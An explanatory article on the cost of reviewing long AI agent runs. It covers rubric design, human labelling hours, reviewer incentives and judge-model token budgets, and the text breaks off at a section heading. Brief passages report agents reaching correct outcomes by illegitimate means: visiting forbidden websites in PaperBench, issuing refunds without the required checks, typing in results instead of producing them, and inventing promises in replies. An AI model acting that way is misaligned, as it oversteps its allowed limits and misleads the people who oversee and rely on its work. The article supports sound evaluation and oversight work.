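# What it costs to review long AI agent runs

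## What a review of an agent run consists of

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs commands, opens files or clicks buttons, reads the results and chooses its next action. One task may take from a few actions to several hundred. Reviewing a run means reading some or all of the record the agent leaves and deciding how well it did. Developers need reviews to compare models and to find faults before users do, and some train new models on the resulting scores.

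A run, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt at one task. It holds the messages, the tool calls and their outputs, any screenshots and the final files. A step is one action together with what the agent saw and wrote around it. These terms vary between sources. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls the attempt a "trial" and the record a "transcript". *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing model graders, counts "spans", where a model's message and the tool's reply are two separate items. A planner who uses someone else's step count should check which unit it is in, since the same run can be about twice as long in spans as in steps.

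A program, a person (here called a reviewer) or a language model (a judge) can grade a run. Programs such as unit tests are fast and nearly free, but Anthropic notes that they can wrongly reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. Review becomes expensive when the work is too open-ended for a program to check. Graders then usually need a rubric, a written list or tree of requirements. Each requirement they grade separately is a criterion. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, law and consulting, each criterion is a short statement that is either true or false of the agent's output, and each task has 1 to 10 criteria, with an average of 4.06. *FinProBench* (2026), which covers financial work, has 38 to 49 per task. Some rubrics have hundreds of criteria.

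### PaperBench and OSWorld-Pro

Two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) show how different reviews can be. The first, OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), uses 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent receives a paper and must write, from scratch, a code repository that reproduces its empirical results. It does not see the rubric and may not look at the original authors' code. The repository must contain a script called reproduce.sh, which the evaluators run on a fresh machine before grading so that they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. Starace and colleagues stopped their agents after 12 hours for practical reasons, but the benchmark does not require that limit.

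Each rubric is a tree. At the root stands the requirement that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions, and the branches split this into smaller and smaller requirements. The splitting stops once an expert who knows the paper could, by the evaluators' estimate, check a requirement in under 15 minutes. These end points are the criteria, 8,316 of them over the 20 papers, and each receives a 1 or a 0. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

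S(parent) = Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If a child with weight 3 passes and its sibling with weight 1 fails, the parent scores 0.75. The weights reflect importance, not difficulty. The root's score is the submission's score. The three types of criterion differ in the evidence a grader looks at.

| Type | What the grader decides | Evidence besides the documentation | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the source code contain a correct implementation? | Source code, reproduce.sh | 3,674 |
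| Execution | Does running the script carry this out successfully? | Source code, reproduce.sh, its log | 4,076 |
| Result match | Do the results agree with the paper's? | reproduce.sh, its log, the files it produced | 566 |

Papers have about 416 criteria on average, but the number ranges from 69 to 1,963. One paper on physics-informed neural networks accounts for nearly a quarter of the criteria. Every paper counts equally in the benchmark's average score, but the grading work grows with the number of criteria, so the mean is a poor guide to how much work any single paper takes to grade.

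The other benchmark is *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which the chip maker NVIDIA released in September 2026. It builds on OSWorld, an older test in which agents operate a desktop computer by screenshot, mouse and keyboard, and a script inspects the files at the end. It has 305 tasks on Linux desktops. A typical task is to turn a spreadsheet into a quarterly business review with a chart, a written report and a slide deck. A language model split each task into subgoals, which people then corrected. Tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average and as many as 27, and the agent must finish the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. The average run has 55.1 steps and the longest has 149. Each step includes a screenshot, the model's reasoning, a description of the action and the code for the click or keystroke.

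People then gave every step four labels: which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible in this environment, whether the step makes progress on it, and whether the step completes it. In the annotation guidelines' worked example, the task has four subgoals: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title, and save the file under a new name. The step "click the New Slide button" targets the subgoal of adding a slide. That subgoal is feasible if the program and the file permit it. The click makes progress if it visibly advances the work, and it completes the subgoal only if the slide now exists for the first time.

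The labels depend on one another. A step with no target gets "no" for the other three labels, and a step aimed at an infeasible subgoal gets "no" for progress and completion. Checking something already confirmed does not count as progress. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 person-hours, because a second person labelled each run blind and the two labellers then compared their work. If they disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the run went back for rework.

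### Grading the product and grading the path

PaperBench grades the repository an agent produces and what the code does when run, while OSWorld-Pro grades the steps the agent took. Wang and colleagues give three reasons for grading the steps. First, a check of the final file gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth, because neither leaves a finished file. Second, a capable agent may reach the right end state by illegitimate means. Third, the end state doesn't show wasted work. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models they tested, sometimes completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on actions unrelated to the task.

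*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides more direct evidence on agents that reach a correct result by illegitimate means. Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk with a written procedure and planted single faults in correct runs, which gave 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without the required eligibility check. When the customer is owed the full price, the payment and the reply are the same as in the correct run, so checking the message and the account can't reveal the fault.

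Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, so a judge that read only the request and the reply could not detect them. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean runs they came from at exactly the same rate. When told to check each step, the same model caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. These runs were only about six steps long and the faults were artificial, so the result does not show that a judge would do as well on a run of several hundred steps.

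A reviewer who checks the agent's steps still has to check its final output. Some of the faults in Mohammadi's study were invented promises in the final reply, and the step-checking judge did badly on these. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

Grading the product of a run takes one decision per rubric criterion, however long the agent worked, while grading the path takes one decision per label at every step. Checking OSWorld-Pro's subgoals at the end of a run would take about 9 decisions. Putting four labels on each of 55 steps takes 220, and labeling the longest run the same way takes 596, though the mental work is somewhat less because some labels follow from others. Product grading can be just as laborious, since PaperBench has 416 criteria per paper, but the rubric fixes that number in advance. The number of decisions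 in path grading grows with the length of the run, and agents are taking on longer tasks.

Some projects compromise between grading only the final output and grading every step. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, people went through each whole run and gave a single verdict of success or failure. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which is closer to PaperBench in subject, gives the judge both the final workspace and the full record of the run, and the judge scores five broad dimensions. Two of these, good use of the computing budget and scientific integrity, would be hard to assess from the repository alone. PaperBench also includes a small path check. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, had people look at the hits, and disqualified 10 of their 646 runs. A search like that may be all the path grading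 a project needs if the concern is one specific kind of misconduct.

### The cost formula

The cost of a review has a part that does not depend on the number of runs and a part that does:

C = F + N × (j + r × h × w)

F is the fixed cost, mainly of writing rubrics and producing the careful human grades, or reference labels, used to test the judge. N is the number of runs. The judge cost per run, j, covers all requests sent to the judge model for that run, which providers bill by the amount of text the model reads and writes. The share of runs that people read is r, the hours one reading takes is h, and the hourly rate is w. If two people read the same run, h is their combined time. The formula leaves out the cost of running the agent itself. With r = 1 and j = 0 it describes a purely human review, and with r = 0 a purely automatic one. The choice between reviewing the product and reviewing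 the path affects j and h, and also F if the reference labels are for single steps.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. Suppose that rubrics and reference labels cost $20,000, that there are 500 runs, that the judge costs $4 per run, and that people read a tenth of the runs at 2 hours each for $50 an hour. Then

C = 20,000 + 500 × (4 + 0.1 × 2 × 50) = 20,000 + 500 × 14 = $27,000

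Of the $7,000 that depends on the number of runs, $2,000 is for the judge and $5,000 is for the readers. Doubling the judge's price would add $2,000. Having people read every run would raise the total to $72,000. Doubling the number of runs would add $7,000 and lower the cost per run from $54 to $34.

One workable threshold for ignoring F is a tenth of the total cost. F falls below that once N exceeds 9F / (j + r × h × w), which in the invented example takes nearly 12,900 runs, far more than most evaluations have. F also grows with the number of different tasks, because each new task needs its own rubric. Running the same tasks more times, with more models or more repeats, spreads the fixed cost over more runs.

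### What the fixed cost buys

PaperBench's rubrics are among the more laborious to write. Two research engineers drafted each one and took it through several rounds of internal review. One of the replicated paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds, and the author's clarifications went into an addendum. Each rubric and its addendum took many tens of hours on average, spread over several weeks. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and they found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

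If "many tens of hours" means 50, one rubric costs $5,000 at the study's hypothetical expert rate of $100 an hour. The automatic judge cost about $66 per submission, so one rubric costs as much as about 76 automatic gradings. The 646 runs come to about 32 per paper, or roughly $2,100 of judging, which is less than half the cost of the rubric. It would take nearly 700 runs of each paper for the rubric to shrink to a tenth of the total. With human graders, grading soon costs more than the rubric, because an expert needs tens of hours for a single submission. After a few dozen submissions, the rubric is a minor part of the total.

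People therefore try to write rubrics with less work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, calls the cost of purely expert-written rubrics prohibitive. Its largest example is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, language models drafted the rubric trees and six experts revised them in two rounds, which took about 150 hours for the whole set. *FinProBench* starts from a rubric for a whole occupational role, and each task inherits 60–70% of its criteria from that rubric. The paper estimates that this cuts the work from about 4 hours per task to about 35 minutes.

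Fully automating rubric writing looks more feasible than it did in early 2025, when Starace and colleagues found that the best models could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared generated rubrics with expert ones on three financial benchmarks by scoring the same answers under both. Its generator agreed most closely with the experts on two benchmarks and roughly tied with a rival on the third. The rival generators mostly named the right items but left out the values that a correct answer must contain, which is a serious gap in a financial rubric.

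I would be careful with savings here, and

 for a simple reason. A reader's slip affects one run, but a wrong criterion affects every run it grades, and no increase in N averages that out. A safer saving may come from the judge. As Starace and colleagues point out, the more reliable the judge, the less finely the rubric has to split the task, so that money spent on j can reduce F.

Reference labels are the other large part of F. *OSReward* needed roughly 800 human hours to give each run a single verdict. Three people labeled each run, and two senior reviewers handled the runs on which they disagreed. Step labels seem to take several times as long, since OSWorld-Pro needed 5,000 hours, although the two projects differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. A team can reuse its labels to test a new judge on the same runs. The labels become less useful when the agents change, because a judge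 that does well on an older agent's short, clumsy runs may do worse on its successor's long, plausible ones. A team that replaces its agent every few months should expect to repeat part of this fixed cost each time.

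## Estimating the hours people need

In the cost formula, h is the number of hours people spend on one run. Published figures for h range from 20 minutes to tens of hours, and a planner who uses a figure from the wrong kind of project can be off by a factor of fifty. The table adds up the time of everyone who read a run, unless otherwise noted, and divides the total by the number of separate decisions.

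| Review | Time per run | Decisions per run | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Counsel*, customer-support runs, one reader | 20 min | One per flagged step | – |
| *Counsel*, data-science coding runs, one reader | 30 min | One per flagged step | – |
| *OSReward*, one reader | 10–14 min | 1 verdict | 10–14 min |
| *OSReward*, all readers | 43 min | 1 verdict | 43 min |
| Wang and colleagues, both readers | 16.4 h | 220 labels | 4.5 min |
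| Starace and colleagues, cost chart | 12 h (assumed) | 416 criteria | 1.7 min |
| Starace and colleagues, design ceiling | 104 h (calculated) | 416 criteria | 15 min |

The *OSReward* rows start from the project's 800 hours and the 1,128 runs that people labelled. The finished benchmark has only 1,019 runs because the senior reviewers removed 109 with quality problems, which had taken about 77 hours at the average rate. Three people read each run, for a total of 3,384 readings, or 14 minutes per reading if they took up all 800 hours. But two senior reviewers also re-examined the 282 runs on which the first three readers disagreed, and the project re-checked 373 candidates for a set of hard cases, so 10 minutes per reading is a closer estimate.

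### The number of decisions

Starace and colleagues give three indications of how long an expert needs to grade one PaperBench submission. In their preliminary experiments, it took "on the order of tens of hours". For their chart of judge accuracy against cost, they assumed 12 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour, or $1,200 per paper. They also allowed at most 15 minutes for each rubric criterion, which implies an upper limit on the total.

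These estimates don't fit together well. Twelve hours spread over the average paper's 416 criteria leaves 1.7 minutes for each, which is barely enough to find the right file. At the full 15 minutes per criterion, the same paper would take 104 hours and cost $10,400. Part of the gap arises because a few huge rubrics raise the average. The median paper has 192 criteria, so 12 hours would allow nearly 4 minutes for each, and the maximum would be 48 hours. The chart also covers only the five papers on which the team tested its judges. Still, the 12 hours is an assumption, and it is lower than what the team reports from experience. It is also the figure people are most likely to use in a budget, because it is given with a price.

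An expert can need far fewer hours than the ceiling because criteria overlap. Someone who has found the training loop can grade several criteria about it at once. In the largest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 criteria are about whether a particular computation ran, so a reader can probably check many of them from one log. Weak submissions take even less time. A submission without the reproduce.sh script scores zero on every execution and result criterion, and these make up 56% of the total, so nobody has to read anything to grade them. The best agent in the team's main experiment scored 21%. Better agents leave more working code to check, so grading them will probably take more hours than the 2025 figures suggest.

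Human grading is impractical at scale even under the low assumption of 12 hours per run. Grading all 646 of the team's runs would take 7,752 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one expert. At 30 hours per run, it would take nearly eleven years.

The number of decisions a reader must make affects review time most clearly in the two projects on computer-use agents. In both, the reader goes through screenshots, the agent's reasoning and its actions. Each *OSReward* reader gave one verdict and a written reason, plus a few tags or ratings, and took 10 to 14 minutes per run. Each OSWorld-Pro reader gave four labels for every step and took about 8 hours per run. Run length accounts for some of this, since many of the *OSReward* runs come from phones and websites, where a run may have only a dozen steps. But even if the average *OSReward* run had just 20 steps, a reader would have spent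 at most about 40 seconds on each step, against 9 minutes in OSWorld-Pro. Readers who need to give only one verdict can skim the routine clicks and slow down where something looks wrong, but they can't do that when they must label every click.

### The length of the run

Wang and colleagues report that an annotator spent 5 to 20 hours per task, depending on the number of steps. The project took 5,000 person-hours, or about 16 per task, which probably includes the second reader's time. An average of 16 hours for the annotator alone would be close to the 20-hour maximum, which is unlikely when runs vary from 5 steps to 149. If the two people split the time evenly, each spent about 8 hours on an average run of 55 steps, or roughly 9 minutes per step.

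At that rate, the choice of agent affects the hours needed as much as the choice of task does. On the same 305 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53 steps, while Minimax M3, a weaker model, averaged 201. One reader labelling every step would need about 8 hours for an average run of the stronger model and 30 hours for the weaker. The 30 hours is likely an overestimate, since a stuck agent repeats itself and a reader can label repeated steps quickly. Still, bad runs do take longer to read, and they are usually the ones a developer most wants to understand. In the runs that people labelled, the agent spent 6.2 steps on a subgoal it completed and 18.8 on one it attempted but could not complete because of the environment. The failed runs in *OSReward* were also markedly longer than the successful ones.

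A planner should take step counts from a handful of runs by the agent under review rather than from a benchmark's published average. It also helps to time a reviewer reading a few of those runs, including at least one long run that failed.

### Expertise and preparation

The 15-minute ceiling in PaperBench applies to an expert who already knows the paper. Anyone else has to learn the paper first, and the same is true of any specialised task. *OSReward* used six computer-science graduate students, who tried out the applications before labelling anything. Wang and colleagues required a bachelor's degree and six months of similar labelling work, then tested candidates on English, Linux (after a training course) and two sample tasks. They sent tasks that involved code to a separate pool of technical annotators. In all, 25 people worked about 200 hours each.

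A reviewer who reads ten agents' attempts at one task has to learn only that task, instead of the ten they would have to learn if each run came from an unrelated task. Assigning runs by task, with the agents' names hidden, therefore saves time.

Review time also depends on the tools. An action such as a click at coordinates 125, 61 is hard to interpret from text alone, so Wang and colleagues drew each action on its screenshot for the readers. The *OSReward* team built a website that replays a run step by step. Neither project measured how much time this saved, but saving ten seconds per step would save about 17 minutes on a run of a hundred screenshots.

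### Finding faults and checking flags

The 20 and 30 minutes in *Counsel* are for a much easier job than the other rows describe. Language models had already read every step and flagged suspected errors. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then judged whether each flag was right, right about the place but badly reasoned, or mistaken. They looked only at runs with at least one flag.

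*Counsel* cites an earlier estimate that reviewing a run from scratch takes about 2 hours on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks that would each take an experienced engineer about an hour. By that estimate, reviewing the agent's work takes about twice as long as doing the task by hand. On PaperBench, grading one attempt takes tens of hours, and the human participants had worked 48 hours when the team compared their scores with the agents'. Reviewing therefore takes substantial time relative to the task itself, at least when the reviewer has to find the faults unaided.

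Checking flags thus looks four to six times faster than reading from scratch, though part of that gap comes from differences between the tasks. Reviewers who check only flags will miss any fault that no judge flagged. *Counsel* openly acknowledges that its data measure how often a judge's complaints are justified, not how many faults the judge misses. To measure a judge's recall, a team still has to read some unflagged runs in full.

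### How many readers

A second reader roughly doubles h. Wang and colleagues originally planned a less time-consuming review, in which an experienced reviewer would comment on the annotator's labels until the work was good. This didn't work well because, although the reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes, they found it hard to give comprehensive feedback on tasks this long. Commenting well on 220 labels requires knowing what all of them should be, which a reviewer doesn't know without working through the run.

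The team therefore had its reviewers label each run blind, then comment on the differences that the labelling software highlighted. This took a full second reading, perhaps 8 hours per run, but it made the feedback complete and produced a clean measurement of how closely two people agree. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.99 for which subgoal a step targets, 0.94 for whether the step completes it, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility. The blind labels also give a fair target for a judge. The second person matched the reference labels on 95.6% of the final subgoal outcomes, so nobody should expect a judge to reach 100%.

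The data in *OSReward* can be used to estimate how much accuracy a team loses by using fewer readers. All three readers agreed on 75% of runs. On each of the other 282 runs, at least one reader was wrong, assuming that the run has a right answer. That is at least 282 wrong readings out of 3,384, so a single reader would mislabel at least 8% of runs on average. The real figure is higher because sometimes two or all three readers were wrong. When the *OSReward* team re-checked its 373 candidate hard cases, it found 18 wrong labels, even after three readings of each run and, for many of those runs, a discussion between two senior reviewers.

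Two readers are a reasonable compromise. Three readers, with two senior reviewers on the 25% of runs where the readers split, take 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 readings per run. Any two of the readers disagreed on about 17% of runs, so the same arrangement with two readers takes 2 + 0.17 × 2, or about 2.3. That is two thirds of the hours, and it finds two thirds of the split runs. It misses the other third, 8% of all runs, because the two readers agree where a third would have objected.

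Having more than one person read only a sample of the runs takes even less time. The *Counsel* annotators all labelled the same 15 runs first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (a measure of agreement similar to kappa that handles more than two readers), and then divided up the rest. The extra readings took 10 to 15 hours in total. The overlap lets a team measure how noisy its labels are, but it doesn't correct the noise in the runs that only one person reads.

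Reviewers can disagree often, even when they are experts grading small, concrete statements. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that runs low-temperature measurements on quantum devices, in sessions of roughly 4 to 14 working hours. A language model extracted 151 claims from the records, and the team broke these into 561 checkable statements. A physicist graded each statement as correct, partly correct or wrong, without knowing which session it came from. A second expert graded 145 of the same statements and gave the same grade on only 65% of them. Kappa was 0.38, even on a version that penalises near misses lightly.

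The two graders differed mostly in strictness. The second expert was more lenient, and about 80% of the disagreements were a single step on the scale. Both graders agreed on the experiment's main comparison, scoring every session in which the agent had the lab's written knowledge base above both sessions in which it had only the software tools. One reader can therefore be enough to tell which of two agents is better, if the same person grades both. A single reader's scores are much less reliable for judging whether an agent gets 60% or 75% of its claims right. This is another reason to assign runs to readers by task, so that a strict reader is equally strict with every agent.

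### Asking narrower questions

The biggest savings come from asking the reader to do less. In the OSWorld-Pro labels, people agreed least on feasibility and progress, so those may be the best place to start cutting. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two are more subjective. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds a feature but also a bug could count as progress or not. Dropping both would halve the number of labels but not the hours, because the reader would still have to look at every step to decide the other two.

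Asking for only one verdict per run saves far more time, but a developer can't learn from a verdict of "failed" where or why the run went wrong. *OSReward* recovers some of this information by asking the reader to tag a failed run with one or more of four kinds of error: planning, action, perception and memory. The reader has just worked out why the run failed, so tagging it takes almost no extra time.

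The quantum-device study used both coarse and fine grading on the same sessions. Besides grading the 561 statements, the expert read each session's notebooks in full and answered two questions: whether the work answered the brief, and how much supervision the same agent would need next time. These two grades clearly separated the sessions with the knowledge base from those without it, so Gomez and colleagues could have stopped there if they only wanted to know whether it helps. The fine grading also showed why it helps. Agents without the knowledge base chose sensible measurements but misread their data more often. That extra detail is worth the expert's time if someone intends to fix the agent, but the time is hard to justify if the result will only be used in a ranking.

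### Showing reviewers the judge's verdict

Many teams will want to show the reviewer the judge's verdict and ask for a yes or no. This is fast, but besides the missed faults described above, there is a risk that the reviewer may just accept a plausible verdict. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) works out what happens when a paid reviewer does this, and the result counts against the hope that a better judge will make human review easier.

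In their model the AI is wrong on a share p of the tasks. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e) and gives them a chance q(e) of catching an error that the AI has made. The final answer is then right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose the reviewer earns R for each correct answer. A little more effort raises the expected pay by R × p × q′(e), where p is the AI's error rate and q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error. A self-interested reviewer stops when this gain no longer covers the extra cost of effort, c′(e). If the AI is rarely wrong, careful reading rarely changes the answer, so it adds little to the reviewer's expected pay.

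With the simple choices q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the reviewer's effort is R × p. To get half effort from a reviewer, R must be 2.5 if the AI errs 20% of the time and 25 if it errs 2% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay rises without limit as p approaches zero, though some schemes can slow the growth. Their proof covers spot checks against known answers and paying people for agreeing with other reviewers. Two reviewers who can both see the judge's verdict may agree simply because both accepted it.

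The proposed remedy is for the organiser to plant wrong AI answers in a small share ρ of tasks and give reviewers a bonus b for each one they correct. In the simple case, if the reviewer values money at face value, effort equals ρ × b and no longer depends on p. Planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 produces half effort whether the AI errs 20% of the time or 2%, and the average bonus is only 0.25 per task. Reviewers have to know the rate of planted errors, because expecting to meet one makes them read carefully.

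This theorem assumes people who maximise their pay and know how often the AI is wrong. A salaried expert who cares about the result may read carefully anyway, so the numbers shouldn't go into a budget. But the mechanism is plausible enough to plan around, and Wang and colleagues evidently took a related risk seriously, since they barred annotators from using language models and checked for signs of cheating such as repeated patterns and suspicious working times.

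For long runs, planting wrong verdicts on single criteria takes much less reviewer time than planting errors in whole runs. If a team has 100 runs that take 8 hours each to read and plants errors in 5 of them, reviewers spend 40 hours on those runs, and five cases are too few to show reliably how often they catch a mistake. In a PaperBench-sized rubric, 5% is about 21 criteria, which the reviewer would have had to grade anyway. The planted mistakes must look like the judge's own, or reviewers will learn to spot them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real errors that people have already corrected, which requires a stock of such corrections.

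The safest arrangement is based on OSWorld-Pro. The reviewer gives a verdict first, then sees the judge's, and looks again only where the two differ. This saves no time on the first reading, but the judge replaces a second human reader, so h is about half of what two human readers would need. If the reviewer and the judge make the same mistake on a run, nothing prompts a second look.

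## Estimating the tokens a judge needs

In the cost formula, j is the judge's bill for one run. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than an average English word, and they convert screenshots into tokens as well. The bill is

j = I × p_in + O × p_out

where I is the number of input tokens the judge reads over all its calls, O is the number of output tokens it writes, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. On OpenAI's current price list, an output token of the GPT-6 models costs five times as much as an input token. A judge reads so much more than it writes, though, that input usually makes up most of the bill.

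I depends on more than the length of the run, because a judge that makes several calls may read the same text each time. With the same judge and the same runs, arranging the calls differently can change the bill by a factor of a hundred.

### Three designs for one benchmark

Wang and colleagues tried three arrangements before settling on a judge for OSWorld-Pro's step labels. They began with one call for every pair of step and subgoal. In each call, they gave the judge one screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action, and asked whether the step targeted that subgoal. If it did, they made further calls for the other three labels. For a run with k steps and m subgoals, the first question takes k × m calls, or about 500 for an average run, and the follow-up questions take up to 165 more.

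These calls are independent, so they can run in parallel. But the judge receives every screenshot at least nine times, and each call includes only its own step. Without information about which subgoal the agent was just working on, the judge can't use the fixed order of the subgoals.

The team then switched to one call per step. Each call listed all the subgoals and the ones the judge had already assigned to earlier steps. This cut the number of calls to k, but the judge had to make them in sequence because each one needed the previous answer. If a call takes ten seconds, judging a 200-step run takes about 33 minutes.

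Wang and colleagues noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier calls, so they put the whole run into a single call. The final prompt contains every step's reasoning, action and screenshot, and the judge returns four labels for each step. A longer run now means a larger request instead of more calls. Some requests held hundreds of screenshots and came to about 500 MB, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the context window (the most text a model can take in at once).

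Wang and colleagues expect this to change as other providers improve their systems. For now, a team that copies the design for long screenshot runs depends on one supplier and can't easily check its judge against another company's. Text-only runs avoid the image limits but still have to fit in the context window.

The single call read 144,566 input tokens for an average run, or about 2,600 per step. The original design would have read each step up to twelve times, for a total of roughly 1.8 million tokens.

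### A run of 200 steps

Suppose a run has 200 steps of 2,000 tokens each, and the judge checks it against ten subgoals. A judge that reads the run once reads 0.4 million tokens. The one-call-per-step design adds only about 0.1 million tokens over the whole run, because the judge's memory is just a list of subgoal numbers that takes five tokens per earlier step.

Many reviews need a fuller memory. Whether a command was sensible often depends on what the agent had learned fifty steps before, so an obvious design is to judge every step with the complete history in front of it. The first call then reads 2,000 tokens, the next 4,000, and the last 400,000. The total is

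2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 40.2 million tokens

or about a hundred times the length of the run.

Prompt caching, the discount on text that the model has just read in an earlier call, removes most of this cost. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. Of the 40.2 million tokens, 0.4 million are new and 39.8 million are repeats, so the bill is equivalent to 0.4 + 0.1 × 39.8, or about 4.4 million tokens at full price. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price for text it stores in the cache, according to a company announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Here that adds the equivalent of 0.1 million tokens.

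The table shows what each arrangement costs with GPT-6 Sol, the middle model in OpenAI's current range, at $2 per million input tokens. It excludes the cost of the judge's output.

| Arrangement | Judge calls | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run in one call | 1 | 0.4 million | $0.80 |
| One call per step, with a short memory | 200 | 0.5 million | $1.00 |
| One call every 50 steps, with the full history | 4 | 1.0 million | $2.00 |
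| One call per step and subgoal | 2,000 | 4.0 million | $8.00 |
| One call per step, with the full history, cached | 200 | 40.2 million | $8.76 |
| One call per step, with the full history, uncached | 200 | 40.2 million | $80.40 |

Over 500 runs, the single call costs $400 and the uncached full history costs $40,200, about 100 times as much. The arrangement can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, since input tokens also cost 100 times as much for the top model, GPT-6 Astra ($10 per million), as for the smallest, GPT-6 Luna ($0.10 per million).

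A judge that makes n evenly spaced calls, each reading everything up to that point, reads the equivalent of (n + 1) / 2 whole runs. The four-call row therefore comes to 2.5 readings, and 200 calls come to 100.5. Doubling the length of a run doubles the cost if the number of calls is fixed, and roughly quadruples it if the judge is called at every step. Caching doesn't change that growth much, and at 400 steps the cached bill is still equivalent to 16.8 million tokens. Calling the judge every 50 steps is a sensible compromise for a team that wants to know roughly where a run went wrong.

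Very long requests can also cost more per token. OpenAI's long-context rate doubles the input price, so the single call in the table might cost $1.60. Wang and colleagues priced all their runs at the short-context rate, but the longest, at 149 steps, would come to about 390,000 tokens, so their published costs may be slightly low.

A planner should estimate the length of a run by measuring the tokens per step on a few real runs, not from the agent's bill. Most agents reread their history at every step, as the full-history judge does, so the bill counts the same tokens many times. The bill for this 200-step run could include 40 million input tokens, a hundred times the 0.4 million that a judge has to read.

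### Separate criteria, caching and batches

These figures cover one pass over the run, and they grow in proportion to the number of criteria if the judge grades each one in its own call. With ten criteria, the single reading takes 4 million tokens and the uncached full history takes 402 million, which costs $804 for one run. PaperBench's rubrics average 416 criteria. Grading that many would take 166 million tokens and cost $333 even if each call read the run only once.

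Caching avoids most of this cost if the run comes first in the prompt and the criterion last, because a provider can reuse only the part of a prompt that matches an earlier one from the beginning. Judging the ten criteria then costs $1.72 instead of $8, including the storage fee, and judging the 416 criteria costs about $34 instead of $333. If the criterion comes first, every call begins differently and is billed at full price.

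The order of the calls matters too. OpenAI keeps cached text for at least 30 minutes on these models. If a team grades the first criterion on all 500 runs before starting the second, the cached text may have expired, so it is better to grade all the criteria for one run before moving to the next.

Providers have also usually offered a batch service, at about half the normal price, for requests that can wait up to a day. A single reading of the run would then cost $0.40, and unlike the caching discount, the batch discount also covers output. Batching is hard to combine with caching because the team doesn't control when the requests run. If the two discounts don't combine, batching is cheaper for one or two calls on the same text, and caching is cheaper for three or more, as when a judge grades a long rubric.

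### Output tokens and reasoning effort

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the provider bills this text as output even though the reader may never see it. The user can usually set how much reasoning the model does. In the OSWorld-Pro tests, every setting used the same 144,566 input tokens per run, so costs differed only because of the number of output tokens and the model's price.

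| Judge | Output per run, no reasoning | Cost per run, no reasoning | Output per run, maximum reasoning | Cost per run, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,069 | $0.62 | 12,004 | $0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,961 | $0.31 | 18,266 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,932 | $0.03 | 18,111 | $0.05 |

The answer itself takes about 2,000 tokens, with four labels for each of 55 steps. On Sol, maximum reasoning multiplies the output by nearly six but raises the bill by only 32%, because the screenshots still account for most of the cost. On Terra and Luna, the bill rises by about 62%.

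Reasoning adds more to the cost when a judge makes many calls, because the judge reasons anew in each call and output tokens get no cache discount. If the judge in the 200-step example writes 5,000 tokens per call, it produces a million output tokens. On GPT-6 Sol these cost $10, more than the $8.76 for the cached input. A team with such a judge should try lowering the reasoning effort before trimming the history.

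Repeating each judgement multiplies the cost of the whole review. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that the judge's average agreement with people varied by no more than 0.6% over three repeats, so they ran each judge only once. A team can make the same check on a few dozen agent runs before paying to repeat the judgement on all of them.

Prices change, so a dollar figure from a paper can be out of date within months. GPT-5.6 Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI cut both prices by about 80% at the end of July, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported. Judging all 305 OSWorld-Pro runs with Luna at maximum reasoning would have cost about $77 at launch and costs $15 at the reduced price.

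Prices can also rise. OpenAI guarantees its promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, $4 for input and $20 for output, only until November 21, 2026. If Sol returns to its launch price of $5 and $30, the same judging will cost about $330 instead of $250. Token counts are therefore safer to record and compare.

### PaperBench's 50 million tokens

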